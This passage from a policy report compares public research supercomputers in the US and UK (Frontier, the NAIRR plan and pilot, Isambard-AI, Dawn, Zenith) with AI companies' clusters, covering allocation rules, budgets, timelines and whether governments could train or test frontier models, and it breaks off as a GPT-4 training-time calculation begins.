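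Ten steps are also little evidence that a run could last for months. According to OLCF's assessment of its own performance in 2023, Frontier averaged 397 hours between system-wide outages, planned or unplanned. Failures of individual parts were much more frequent. OLCF slides quote Justin Whitt, who directed the Frontier project, as saying that the time between failures on such a large machine is a matter of hours. A long run would therefore have to save its progress often.

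Oak Ridge researchers finished training smaller models, including FORGE, a family of language models for science with up to 26 billion parameters. There is therefore good evidence from 2023 that part of Frontier could train models of this size, but much weaker evidence that the whole machine could train a frontier model.

### Who got time on the machines

Three programmes distributed most of the time at Oak Ridge and Argonne. They measured it in node-hours, meaning one server for one hour.

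INCITE was the largest programme, with up to 60% of the available time. It was open to researchers and companies from any country, whoever funded them, and expressly welcomed AI projects (INCITE, *Overview and Policies*, 2023). Scientists reviewed each proposal for its merit, and computing experts checked whether the team's software was ready for the machine. Historically, only a quarter to a third of new proposals succeeded.

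The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), run by the department's Office of Science, could award up to 30% of the time and favoured work related to the department's mission. It also awarded time on Perlmutter. The directors of the two computing facilities gave out the rest, mainly to help teams prepare for the larger programmes. INCITE's policies list the directors' share as 10% in one passage and up to 20% in another.

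The split on Frontier was different in its first year. OLCF reports that INCITE projects received 46.4% of the time delivered, ALCC projects 37.6% and the directors' projects only 0.9%. The remaining 15.1% went to the Exascale Computing Project, the department's programme for preparing scientific software for machines like Frontier. INCITE teams used less than their share for much of the year because they were still getting used to the new machine, and in November Oak Ridge moved their jobs up the queue. Even so, Frontier was busy 86% of the time.

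For 2024, INCITE expected to award 500,000 to one million node-hours per project on Frontier and 100,000 to 250,000 on Polaris, which are large grants by scientific standards. A grant of 250,000 node-hours on Polaris would have provided a million A100-hours, almost exactly what Meta used to train the largest LLaMA model. A million node-hours on Frontier, at the 36% utilisation that Dash and colleagues achieved with the GPT-3-sized model, would have provided about 2 × 10^24 operations, six times as many as were used to train GPT-3. A good academic team could therefore have hoped for enough computing to train a model one generation behind the frontier.

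No project could have trained a frontier model under these rules. A million node-hours equals four and a half days on the whole of Frontier, and the average award from the directors' share, 24,853 node-hours, equals less than three hours. Using all of Frontier for 90 days would take 20.3 million node-hours, slightly more than the 19.9 million that INCITE committed to all its Frontier projects in 2023. ORNL's *Exascale blastoff* reports that more than 1,200 users got access when the machine opened fully, and Oak Ridge would have had to turn away many of them to make room for one such job.

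Frontier's managers did favour big jobs. Jobs that used at least a fifth of its servers took up 79% of the time in 2023. But the queue rules in ORNL (2024) limit even the largest jobs to 12 hours, so a team with a longer run has to save its work and queue again. A three-month run would have needed about 180 jobs, unless Oak Ridge had made an exception.

INCITE's yearly calendar made it hard to study a new model quickly. The program took proposals from mid-April to the end of June, announced its decisions at the end of October and gave access in January. A team that decided to apply when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 could not have started under INCITE until January 2024. A small project could have begun much sooner through the directors, who accepted requests all year and awarded from 1,000 to 200,000 node-hours or more.

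INCITE's confidentiality rules also matter for testing. Users who wanted to keep their results private had to pay the full cost of the computing, although using private software or data did not by itself incur the charge. A team testing a company's model could perhaps have avoided paying by publishing its results, but that would be unwise if it found, for example, that the model could help people make weapons.

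The department could grant computing time outside its normal competition. Its allocation policy, ASCR (2017), allowed ALCC to support work on national emergencies and to take proposals at any time of the year. In March 2020, the department and other supercomputer owners had already set up a fast review process for COVID-19 research. A government that considered testing AI models urgent could probably have obtained time on these machines within weeks, though it would have had to take that time from other users.

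## What could US university researchers use, and what would the National AI Research Resource have added?

University researchers could apply for time on the Department of Energy's machines, but they usually got supercomputer time through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science. NSF pays universities to run supercomputers and distributes time on them through a programme called ACCESS, which replaced an older one in September 2022. None of these machines had nearly as many AI accelerators as Frontier or Perlmutter. In January 2023 a government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would have added far more computing.

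### A few hundred GPUs per machine

Three of the main academic systems for AI had roughly these accelerators in 2023:

| System | Location | Accelerators | A100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Illinois | 440 Nvidia A100, 400 Nvidia A40 | 630 |
| Lonestar6 | Texas | 250 Nvidia A100 | 250 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh | 280 Nvidia V100 | 110 |

The A40 is a cheaper chip with about half the A100's peak 16-bit speed. Texas universities paid for Lonestar6, mainly for their own researchers to use. It opened with 48 A100s, and some of its other A100s may have arrived during 2023.

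Together the three systems came to about 1,000 A100-equivalents, roughly a seventh of Perlmutter. They were in three different states, so nobody could have combined them to train one large model. Training the largest LLaMA model, which took Meta three weeks, would have taken more than three months on all of Delta's A100s.

ACCESS awarded computing time in credits, and the number of credits needed for an hour differed between machines. A researcher could get 400,000 credits by submitting a short project description. Larger awards went up to 1.5 million and 3 million credits, and anyone who needed more had to go through a full review, held twice a year. One credit covered about an hour on a single core of a general-purpose processor, while an hour on a GPU used tens of credits. At 50 credits per GPU-hour, for example, 3 million credits would have provided 60,000 GPU-hours. That is enough to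 fine-tune many small models, but only about 6% of the GPU time Meta used for the largest LLaMA model.

### The plan of January 2023

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The task force had to determine whether a shared national resource for AI research was feasible and advisable, and how to build one. Its 12 members came equally from universities, government and private organisations, and one was a vice-president of Google's cloud business. *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) sets out the task force's proposal.

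NAIRR would have given researchers access, through one website, to computing, data and software from universities, national laboratories (possibly including those of the Department of Energy) and companies. An independent organisation would have run the website and coordinated the providers. NSF would have overseen that organisation, and a committee of several federal agencies would have decided NAIRR's overall direction.

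The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years:

- $2.25 billion for the computing, data and other resources themselves
- $370 million for the organisation running NAIRR
- $30 million for outside evaluation

These items add up to $2.65 billion. The government would have committed $750 million to new resources every two years, and each provider's funding would have lasted up to six years. Once NAIRR was complete, about a third of it would therefore have been replaced or updated every two years. At least 18 providers would have taken part.

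The task force planned for researchers to get access within 21 months of the programme's launch. Even if Congress had approved the money on the day the plan came out, NAIRR might not have opened until October 2024, so the task force also suggested a pilot on existing machines, which could have started much sooner.

### What $2.6 billion would have bought

The NAIRR Task Force based its budget on what ordinary users of research supercomputers had needed, not on the cost of training a frontier model. It looked at one agency's spending from 2016 to 2021, adjusted for researchers having requested more time than was available, and concluded that about 19,000 users would have needed just over $1 billion of computing, or about $53,000 each. It then assumed that a typical NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of those machines, and that the number of AI researchers would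 grow quickly.

NAIRR's planned capacity was large. It was to open with 48 to 60 million server-hours, with four GPUs per server, and grow to 140 to 180 million. If these are yearly totals, as the task force's reference to "teams per year" suggests, the opening capacity equals 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running continuously, and the full capacity 64,000 to 82,000. The task force didn't specify the type of GPU. It expected full capacity near the end of the second year in one passage and by the fourth year in another.

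At full size, the National AI Research Resource could have given 150,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on a server. Alternatively, it could have given half as many people the same number of hours each while supporting up to 120 teams a year on problems as large as training GPT-3. GPT-3 was two and a half years old when the plan for the resource came out, but few academics could have trained a similar model.

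However, no single new machine would have been very large. The task force wanted to cap each provider's award at $200 million, with about $90 million for equipment and the rest for running it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the retail price of an H100 at about $30,000 in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024). At that price, $90 million would buy 3,000 H100s, with nothing left for servers or a network. Those chips would be equivalent to 9,500 A100s, or about a fifth of Microsoft's Eagle.

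The most ambitious technical requirement was at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters. The task force suggested either buying such a machine or using an existing one. The plan for the finished NAIRR included the machine, but it was only "preferably" to be available at launch.

A machine could have met the trillion-parameter requirement without being able to train a frontier model, because training time also depends on how much text a model learns from. At 40% utilisation, 3,000 H100s could train a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3 was trained on, in two and a half weeks. With the 20 trillion tokens that Dash and colleagues assumed for Frontier, the same chips would need more than three years. The two models that the task force mentioned as having passed a trillion parameters, one from Google and one from Beijing, used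 only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they took much less computation to train than their size suggests.

### The open and secure zones

The NAIRR Task Force wanted to divide NAIRR into at least two zones with different security rules. One zone, NAIRR-Open, would have been for ordinary research and teaching, where ease of use mattered most. Users would have signed in once to reach all its resources, and the zone would have followed practices that university computing centres had developed over two decades.

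NAIRR-Secure was for data that the law protects, such as medical records and confidential government statistics. It would have consisted of one or more closed environments with common security rules, run by a specialised provider that monitored them. NAIRR as a whole was to follow a framework known as the Five Safes:

- The managers approve each project.
- Users sign security agreements and take training.
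- Researchers work in a controlled setting.
- The managers protect the data, for instance against attempts to identify the people in them.
- The managers check results before they leave the system.

These rules would mainly have stopped researchers from misusing or leaking information about other people. A company's model weights are also confidential, but protecting them from a foreign intelligence service might have required much stronger measures. The secure zone would also have opened later, because the task force expected the first users to get only open data while it worked out the legal arrangements for other data.

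### Testing in the plan

The NAIRR Task Force expected NAIRR to help fields including AI auditing, testing and safety. It also recommended giving researchers access to testbeds, which are real or simulated environments for trying out AI systems. It distinguished comparison testbeds, where researchers measure a new method against others, from validation testbeds, where developers decide whether a complete system is ready for the next stage of development. Validation testbeds on NAIRR were to serve early-stage research and work on turning research into practical tools, not the validation of commercial products.

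This rule would have prevented OpenAI from using a NAIRR testbed to show that GPT-4 was ready for sale. A university group could still have proposed to measure the biases of a commercial model such as GPT-4, and the task force wanted civil society groups to use NAIRR to study AI's effects on society. Federal agencies were also among NAIRR's main intended users, so an agency could have applied to test a model for research purposes.

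NAIRR's procedures would have been quick enough for some of this work. Staff would have answered requests for up to about $1,000 of computing within two weeks, and panels would have considered larger ones every quarter. Managers could also have given out 5–10% of the resources at their discretion, for example in an emergency. At NAIRR's opening capacity, that would have been roughly 1,100 to 2,700 GPUs. But the plan called for a public register listing each project's research questions and methods, which would have been awkward for a team testing whether a model could help people make weapons.

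Researchers would still have needed access to the model. The task force hoped that companies would contribute models and other resources in return for time on NAIRR, but left this to negotiation. The year before, *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*, from a research institute called the Centre for the Governance of AI, had suggested a more direct approach. It recommended that researchers be able to spend their NAIRR budgets on querying large models through an API, and that the government look for ways to encourage companies to offer such access. With API access, the developer would have kept the weights on its own computers.

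### Anthropic's proposal for 100,000 GPUs

In a submission dated 29 June 2022, Anthropic wrote that NAIRR would need a cluster of around 100,000 GPUs to be truly competitive, which would cost roughly $4 billion for three years. The submission appears in OSTP's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023), a collection of 23 responses to the task force's interim report. The interim report had no budget, and the company was writing seven months before the $2.6 billion plan. Anthropic's proposal would have cost about three times as much per year as that plan.

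The two proposals were closer in GPU count than this suggests, since the finished NAIRR would have had the equivalent of 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously. But the task force's GPUs would have been spread over many providers, while Anthropic had a single large cluster in mind. Anthropic also suggested setting aside about 30% of NAIRR's capacity for a few projects building industry-scale models. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that share would be 30,000, more than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4.

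Anthropic pointed out that companies developed almost all the largest models and tightly controlled access to them. It wanted academics to be able to build and study equivalent models. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2022) told a Senate committee that industry would probably keep defining the frontier, but that universities should be able to work close enough to it to help check the safety of new systems.

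This is a good argument for letting universities train large models, but a weaker one for the claim that testing needs a huge cluster. Anthropic itself called the study of existing models "relatively low-cost" in its submission to OSTP, and cited an estimate that a project on bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of computing. A university that could query the companies' models would not have needed to build a copy for such work. Without that access, it would have had to build its own model, and its findings might not have applied to the companies' models.

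The task force's plan was better suited to its own aim of giving more people access. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023) describes the problem as a lack of opportunity for researchers outside well-resourced companies, organisations and universities. The task force proposed to judge NAIRR partly by the number and diversity of its users. By that standard, giving 150,000 people 1,000 server-hours each would have been a major achievement, even if none of them trained a frontier model.

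The two aims competed for the same money. Clark estimated that training a frontier model cost $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023. NAIRR's $375 million a year for resources would have paid for four to seven such models and nothing else. Anthropic's 30% share would have paid for one or two a year, leaving the rest for everyone else. This would have been a reasonable compromise in 2023, but Clark thought a single model might cost $1 billion by the end of 2025 or later.

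### The pilot and the bills

NSF and other federal agencies launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, exactly a year after the White House released the plan. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) described the pilot as a first step towards the full resource. Anthropic was one of the pilot's 25 partners from outside government.

*The NAIRR Pilot*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, put the pilot's initial computing capacity at 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 5,000 H100s. That count assumes a slower version of the H100 than the one in Eagle. The same capacity is equivalent to about 3,800 of Eagle's H100s, or 12,000 A100s.

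The Department of Energy contributed Summit, which alone was equivalent to about 11,000 A100s, so the university machines and other contributions added relatively little. Oak Ridge shut Summit down in November 2024, which removed most of the pilot's original capacity. Newer university systems, such as DeltaAI in Illinois, have replaced part of that capacity.

CSET judged the initial capacity sufficient to train some of the largest foundation models, which is arithmetically correct. At 40% utilisation, the whole pilot would have needed a little over six months to perform the 2.5 × 10^25 operations that OpenAI plausibly used for GPT-4. But nearly all of that computation would have had to run on Summit's older GPUs, which would have meant stopping every other project on the machine.

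Congress did not provide the $2.6 billion. In July 2023 members of both chambers introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would have established NAIRR in law. Clark told a House committee in February 2024 that Anthropic supported the bill. He also suggested that NAIRR host openly released models, so that researchers could develop ways of testing frontier models and assess how people might misuse the open ones. Researchers would not have needed developers' consent to study the open models, because anyone can download the weights, but the proposal would not have covered GPT-4 or Anthropic's own Claude.

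That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill, and supporters reintroduced it in the House a few months later. In the meantime the pilot relied on the agencies' existing programmes and on donations. President Biden's budget request for 2025 included $30 million for the pilot, about 7% of what the task force had wanted to spend in a year.

The Trump administration continued the pilot, a decision that Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed. In August 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre and offered up to $35 million, compared with the $370 million that the task force had budgeted for this work. A month later, *Intro to National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) was still explaining to researchers how to apply and the common reasons for rejection.

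By July 2026 NSF was describing NAIRR as "a scalable national infrastructure", but it offered researchers much less than the task force had planned. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for staff and students at the University of California, Riverside, recommends the pilot for training jobs that need hundreds of A100s or H100s. It also lists free credits for querying models from OpenAI and Anthropic, similar to what the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2022.

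## What public AI computing did the UK have, and what did the Future of Compute Review propose?

In early 2023, British academics had about as much AI computing as the users of Delta, Lonestar6 and Bridges-2 in the United States, but they had no larger national machine comparable to Perlmutter or Summit. The government had asked a panel of five experts, chaired by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google, to assess the country's computing needs over the next decade. The panel's Future of Compute Review, published in March 2023, called for at least 3,000 accelerators for AI by that summer and an exascale supercomputer by 2026. The government eventually bought more accelerators than the panel had asked for, but most came into full service two years late. It cancelled the supercomputer in 2024 and revived the project in 2025.

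### 984 A100s on three machines

A footnote in the UK government's review lists 984 A100s that researchers could use: 456 on Tursa, 320 on Cambridge's CSD3 and 208 on Baskerville. The table also includes ARCHER2 and JADE, which had an older type of Nvidia chip.

| System | Accelerators | A100-equivalents | Demand, according to managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2, Edinburgh | None in its main system | 0 | 88% busy since launch |
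| Tursa, Edinburgh | 456 Nvidia A100 | 456 | Its operator, DiRAC, was 120% oversubscribed |
| CSD3, Cambridge | 320 Nvidia A100 | 320 | Fully allocated six months ahead |
| Baskerville, Birmingham | 208 Nvidia A100 | 208 | 82% busy in 2022, with a peak of 96% |
| JADE, Daresbury | 504 Nvidia V100 | 200 | At its target of 80% of academic time |

The five machines together are equivalent to about 1,200 A100s. The panel did not explain whether DiRAC's users had asked for 1.2 or 2.2 times the time available, but either way they wanted more than DiRAC could provide. DiRAC also planned to add 256 A100s to Tursa during 2023, which would have brought the national total to 1,240.

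ARCHER2's 5,860 servers suited simulations of climate or aircraft noise, but they had no accelerators, so they were of little use for training neural networks. Tursa had the most A100s, but DiRAC ran its machines mainly for theoretical research, so AI researchers could not expect exclusive use of it.

The Future of Compute Review put the UK's share of the world's computing capacity at 1.3% in November 2022, when no British machine ranked in the top 25. In 2005 the UK had been level with Japan and behind only the United States. The 1.3% figure appears to come from Top500 scores. Britain's share of AI computing was probably lower, because ARCHER2 had no accelerators, while the company clusters missing from the Top500 list had many.

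This shortage affected the quantum chemistry project that Imperial College London and DeepMind took to Germany. The researchers used neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation, which describes how the electrons in a molecule behave. Their method matched and often beat the best conventional ones for small molecules. In the UK, their 850,000 GPU-hours would have taken 36 days on all 984 A100s, or eleven weeks on the whole of Tursa, with no one else using the machines. The team's industrial partners couldn't give it access to their internal machines either, so collaborating with a leading AI company did not guarantee a university group the use of that company's chips.

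Other groups relied partly on donated computing time. Researchers at University College London and King's College London, who were modelling brain scans, bought a few dozen accelerators and used Nvidia's Cambridge-1 supercomputer for free. The panel considered such arrangements too haphazard to support important public research. It also warned that academics who depended on companies for computing lost some of their independence, with consequences for oversight and safety.

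UK researchers could get more computing time on European machines. One told the panel they had received six times as many GPU-hours through the EU as were available in the UK. But many of those machines were due to close by 2027, and the panel expected the UK to have no direct access to their successors. The UK has since joined EuroHPC, the European partnership that runs them.

### Why 3,000 accelerators?

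The panel proposed an AI Research Resource (AIRR) with at least 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators, open to academics and companies. Any AI researcher in the country could get individual accelerators for small experiments, as in Canada, while those with larger projects would apply through frequent competitions.

The panel based the number on what British academics already had, what other countries were investing and what large training runs required. It gave no formula, but it did name two training runs that it wanted the UK to surpass:

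- Researchers in France had trained BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on 384 A100s for four months. They used Jean Zay, a public supercomputer.
- Chinese academics and a start-up had trained GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, on 768 A100s for more than two months.

The BLOOM and GLM-130B runs each used about 1.1 million A100-hours, assuming GLM-130B took exactly two months. A team using all 3,000 of AIRR's accelerators could have completed either run in 15 days, even if the chips were no faster than A100s. More realistically, one team could have used 768 accelerators for two months and left three-quarters of AIRR to everyone else. Tursa also had enough A100s for a run like BLOOM's, but DiRAC would have had to hand over most of the machine for four months.

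The target was modest. Its yardsticks, BLOOM and GLM-130B, were among the best models that academics had trained, but they belonged to GPT-3's generation, and OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4. The panel knew how much more the companies had, since it cited Meta's 21,400 A100s and Anthropic's proposal for 100,000 GPUs in the United States. It described 3,000 as enough for the immediate term and wanted the number to grow with demand.

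The summer 2023 deadline was only a few months away, and suppliers had told the panel that an exascale machine would take about 18 months from contract to operation. The panel therefore suggested renting from commercial cloud companies at first, which would also have shown how much computing AI researchers needed. Renting was the only plausible way to meet the deadline, but the government chose to build its own machines.

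### Access to companies' models

The panel also thought that public machines should let companies share their models securely with selected users. It called this "structured access", which means letting people use a model in specified ways without giving them a copy of its weights. For example, a developer could have put a model on a machine in Cambridge for approved academics to run but not download.

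This was close to what a government would have needed to test a frontier model on a public machine. However, the panel did not discuss how the machine's operators would protect the weights or why a company would agree to take part. It also left the idea out of its formal recommendations. Its recommendation on AIRR covers accelerators, datasets and skilled staff, but not models.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had recommended structured access in its evidence to the panel as a way to prevent misuse while allowing safe use. Two of its researchers returned to the subject after the review came out. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues argue in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that AIRR should offer API access to frontier models as well as computing. They write that one reason to give academics more accelerators is to let them scrutinise such models, and that access to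 the models would achieve this more directly.

For testing, this argument is convincing. With 3,000 accelerators, academics could have built another model like BLOOM, but they might have learned little about GPT-4 from its faults. API access would also have cost much less and left the weights on the developer's computers. But the developer would have controlled what testers could do, and the testers could not have examined the weights. One of the five signatories, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI, so at least one person at a frontier developer found the proposal reasonable, though his signature did not commit the company.

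Whittlestone and colleagues also criticised the panel for giving the risks of advanced AI only a short paragraph, which suggested that the government might consider safety oversight of AI research and support work on ways to monitor how people use large amounts of computing. Whittlestone's group wanted firmer rules that would have required any team requesting a large amount of computing from AIRR to show that it would act responsibly or to submit its system to outside review. This requirement would have been easy to add to AIRR's application process, but it would not have affected companies that trained models on their own clusters.

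### An exascale machine in two phases

The exascale project was to serve all of British science, with AI as one of its main uses. The UK government's review proposed two phases:

- In phase 1, the government would immediately buy a machine with at least 250 petaflop/s, about twelve times as fast as ARCHER2.
- In phase 2, it would add compatible hardware to reach at least one exaflop/s (1,000 petaflop/s) within two years of phase 1 and no later than 2026.

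Most British scientific programs ran on general-purpose processors, and many would need rewriting to run on accelerators. Phase 1 would have given programmers a machine to practise on before the government paid for the rest. The panel also expected ARCHER2 to close in 2025, so waiting for a complete exascale machine could have left scientists without a replacement in the meantime. For comparison, the panel noted that Frontier had cost about $600 million and that Germany had budgeted €500 million for its planned exascale machine.

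The exascale machine could have provided much more AI computing than the 3,000 accelerators. Frontier achieves about 1.2 exaflop/s on Linpack and has 46,000 A100-equivalents. At the same ratio, phase 1 would have had about 10,000 A100-equivalents and the complete machine about 40,000. But the ratio would have depended on the chips the government chose, and AI researchers would have had to share the machine with climate scientists, engineers and physicists.

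### From £100 million to £300 million

techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published* reports that the government committed £900 million to exascale and AI computing alongside the review, and the Chancellor confirmed the investment in his budget later in March. AIRR's initial share was £100 million.

In September 2023 the government announced Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI at the University of Bristol. On 1 November, as it opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, it tripled AIRR's funding to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* sets out the plan for two machines:

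- Isambard-AI would have 5,000 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build it.
- Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, would have more than 1,000 Intel chips. Dell and a small British company, StackHPC, would supply it.

Isambard-AI's budget comes to £45,000 per chip, presumably including servers, network and other costs. At that price, the original £100 million would have bought about 2,200 chips, fewer than the panel's minimum of 3,000. The new money increased AIRR to about twice that minimum.

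The government also promised more than 30 times the capacity of the UK's largest public AI computing tools. This seems to compare both new machines with a single existing one. The announced chips come to about 18,500 A100-equivalents, at 989 trillion FLOP/s per Nvidia chip and about 840 trillion per Intel chip. That is about 16 times the total for all the public machines the panel had counted.

The Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of advanced models, was to have priority on both machines. This was a change from ARCHER2, where panels awarded time mainly for scientific merit. The government said researchers would use AIRR to test the safety features of advanced models, but it didn't say whether they would run those models on AIRR or query them through an API.

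### Dawn in 2023, Isambard-AI in 2025

The government expected Dawn to start within two months and AIRR as a whole to be running from summer 2024. Dawn kept roughly to this timetable, and ITPro's *Dawn, one of the UK’s most powerful supercomputers* dates its launch to 2023. On paper, Dawn's chips were equivalent to about 2,700 A100s, more than twice as many as the panel had found in the whole country. But they were Intel chips, so programs written for Nvidia chips needed changes, much as they did on Frontier.

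Isambard-AI took longer. Some researchers used it under an early access scheme, but the complete machine did not open until July 2025, when the government formally launched AIRR. This was two years after the panel's deadline and a year after the government's own. In 2023, the UK's public AI computing consisted of the old machines and, at the end of the year, Dawn.

The finished Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. Together they provide about 17,000 A100-equivalents, slightly more than Meta's Research SuperCluster had in May 2023. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who led the project, said in ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* that his team had designed the machine so that users of commercial clouds could move their code over and run it immediately. This was a considerable advantage over Frontier or Dawn for anyone who wanted to run a company's model.

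The government had announced Isambard-AI at more than 200 petaflop/s, which was also close to the panel's target for the first phase of exascale. But the machine was for AI research, and there was no guarantee of a second phase, so other scientists still needed a replacement for ARCHER2.

### The exascale project stops and starts again

The government chose Edinburgh as the site of the exascale machine in October 2023. In August 2024 the new Labour government, elected in July, withdrew £800 million from the project, along with £500 million that its Conservative predecessor had promised for a further expansion of AIRR. Ministers said the previous government had never budgeted for these promises. The cuts did not affect the £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn.

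The government revived the project in June 2025, committing up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published a month later, plans for the machine to replace ARCHER2 in 2027 and to handle both simulations and AI. Its projected capacity would have put it among the world's five fastest supercomputers in 2025. Microsoft's Eagle was then fifth with 561 petaflop/s, so little more than half an exaflop/s could be enough to qualify. The revived project may therefore deliver less computing power than the panel wanted, at least a year later.

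Other machines besides ARCHER2 also needed replacing. According to the roadmap, most of the UK's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, so some of the new computing would replace lost capacity rather than add to the total.

### AIRR in 2026

The roadmap lists AIRR's capacity in 2025 as 21 "AI exaFLOPS", and the government plans for 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Both figures are much higher than 16-bit peaks. Isambard-AI's chips provide 5.4 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about a quarter of the 2025 figure. Counting 8-bit operations doubles that 5.4, and assuming sparsity doubles it again to 21.6, close to the roadmap's 21.

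AIRR, including Dawn, opened with a peak 16-bit performance equal to about 20,000 A100s. The 2030 target of 420 exaflops would equal about 340,000 A100s if the government kept counting in the same way. But newer chips can also do 4-bit operations, and if the government counts those, it could reach the target with much less 16-bit computing.

AIRR's next expansion was at Cambridge, where the government announced £36 million in January 2026 to increase its capacity sixfold by the spring (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The new machine, Zenith, uses AMD's MI355X chips. The University of Cambridge officially launched it in June, but researchers did not get early access until August.

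If "sixfold" refers to Dawn's 16-bit peak, AIRR's machines at Cambridge now total about 16,000 A100-equivalents, and AIRR as a whole about 33,000. These estimates are rough because the government may have compared the chips at a lower precision, and because a separate programme for general scientific computing also helped fund Zenith, so not all of it belongs to AIRR.

Zenith is easier to use for AI than Frontier was in 2023, although both have AMD chips. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* says that programs written for Nvidia GPUs in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, generally run unchanged. According to an early version of the guide, a standard tool for starting training jobs failed when a job used more than one server. But each server has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, so users can run some very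 large models on a single server.

The programme now also includes rented computing. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) records that applications for cloud access opened in July, more than three years after the panel suggested renting as a quick way to start.

The roadmap also changed who gets time on AIRR. It divides the capacity among general users, scientific projects that match national priorities, and two government bodies with guaranteed shares. One is the Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies. The other is the AI Security Institute, which succeeded the Frontier AI Taskforce and has used Isambard-AI for its own research. The institute can use its share to evaluate models, look for ways to make them misbehave, and study the risks of frontier AI.

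The institute decides how to use this time, so it does not have to compete with academics or wait for a panel to approve each project. The government also wants its computing to be in "trusted environments", which matters for confidential work. However, the guarantee in the UK government's roadmap does not specify a number of chips or hours, or oblige any company to put a model on the machines.

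## How large was the gap between public machines and the developers' clusters?

At the end of 2023, Frontier at Oak Ridge had about the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as Eagle, the largest company cluster with a published benchmark result, and 47 times that of all the A100s British researchers could use. The US government could have made room for a training run on the scale of GPT-4's on a machine it already owned by turning away the scientists using it, while the British government would have needed more chips.

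### The machines side by side

The table uses these maximum 16-bit speeds per chip, in trillions of FLOP/s: 989 for Nvidia's H100, about 840 for Intel's GPU Max, 383 for AMD's MI250X, 312 for the A100, 275 for Google's TPU v4 and 125 for the V100.

| System | Owner | Chips | 16-bit peak (10^18 FLOP/s) | A100-equivalents | In operation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Public, US | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 54 | 172,000 | January 2025 | Laboratory's specification |
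| Frontier | Public, US | 37,632 MI250X | 14.4 | 46,200 | April 2023 | Laboratory's count, benchmark |
| Eagle | Microsoft | 14,400 H100 | 14.2 | 45,600 | November 2023 | Benchmark entry |
| Oklahoma cluster | Google | 32,768 TPU v4 | 9.0 | 28,900 | 2022 | Company statement |
| GPT-4 cluster | Microsoft, for OpenAI | about 25,000 A100 | 7.8 | 25,000 | 2022 | Unconfirmed reports |
| Research SuperCluster | Meta | 16,000 A100 | 5.0 | 16,000 | May 2023 | Company statement |
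| Summit | Public, US | 27,648 V100 | 3.5 | 11,100 | 2019 | Laboratory's count, benchmark |
| Perlmutter | Public, US | 7,168 A100 | 2.2 | 7,200 | 2021 | Laboratory's counts, which differ |
| One TPU v4 pod | Google | 4,096 TPU v4 | 1.1 | 3,600 | 2022 | Company statement |
| Dawn | Public, UK | over 1,000 Intel GPU Max | 0.8 | 2,700 | End of 2023 | Government announcement |
| A100s on three research machines | Public, UK | 984 A100 | 0.3 | 984 | By March 2023 | Government review |

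Pilz and colleagues give the same totals for Frontier (1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s) and Summit (3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s) in their main table, which confirms that the higher figure for Summit in their footnote is a misprint.

Some of the chip counts are uncertain. Perlmutter may have had only about 6,100 A100-equivalents in 2023. Frontier has grown since 2023. *Frontier Exascale Architecture AMD MI250x and HPE Slingshot* (Holmen, 2024) lists 9,408 servers in 74 cabinets, while the current OLCF user guide lists 9,856 in 77, so using the current guide would overstate the size of the 2023 machine by about 5%.

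Aurora had by far the highest peak performance, but it was not yet open to researchers in 2023, so Frontier was the largest public machine American researchers could use.

Frontier and Eagle had nearly equal peak speeds, but Frontier was about twice as fast on Linpack. It also had 4.8 million gigabytes of memory in total, against about 1.2 million for Eagle if each H100 had the usual 80 gigabytes. But Eagle was only part of the machine that Microsoft was building for OpenAI, so the near-equal peaks probably make public machines look closer to the developers' clusters than they were.

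Before Frontier opened, researchers prepared their programs on Crusher, a test machine that was one of Oak Ridge's smaller systems. According to Quality Digest, it had 192 servers with four MI250X cards each. That is equivalent to about 940 A100s, nearly as many as British researchers had in the whole country.

### How long a run like GPT-4's would have taken

A more concrete way to compare the machines is to ask how long each would have needed to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The calculation below rounds this to 2 × 10^25 and assumes 35% utilisation, close to what Dash and colleagues measured on part of Frontier. For the reported GPT-4 cluster, it runs as follows:

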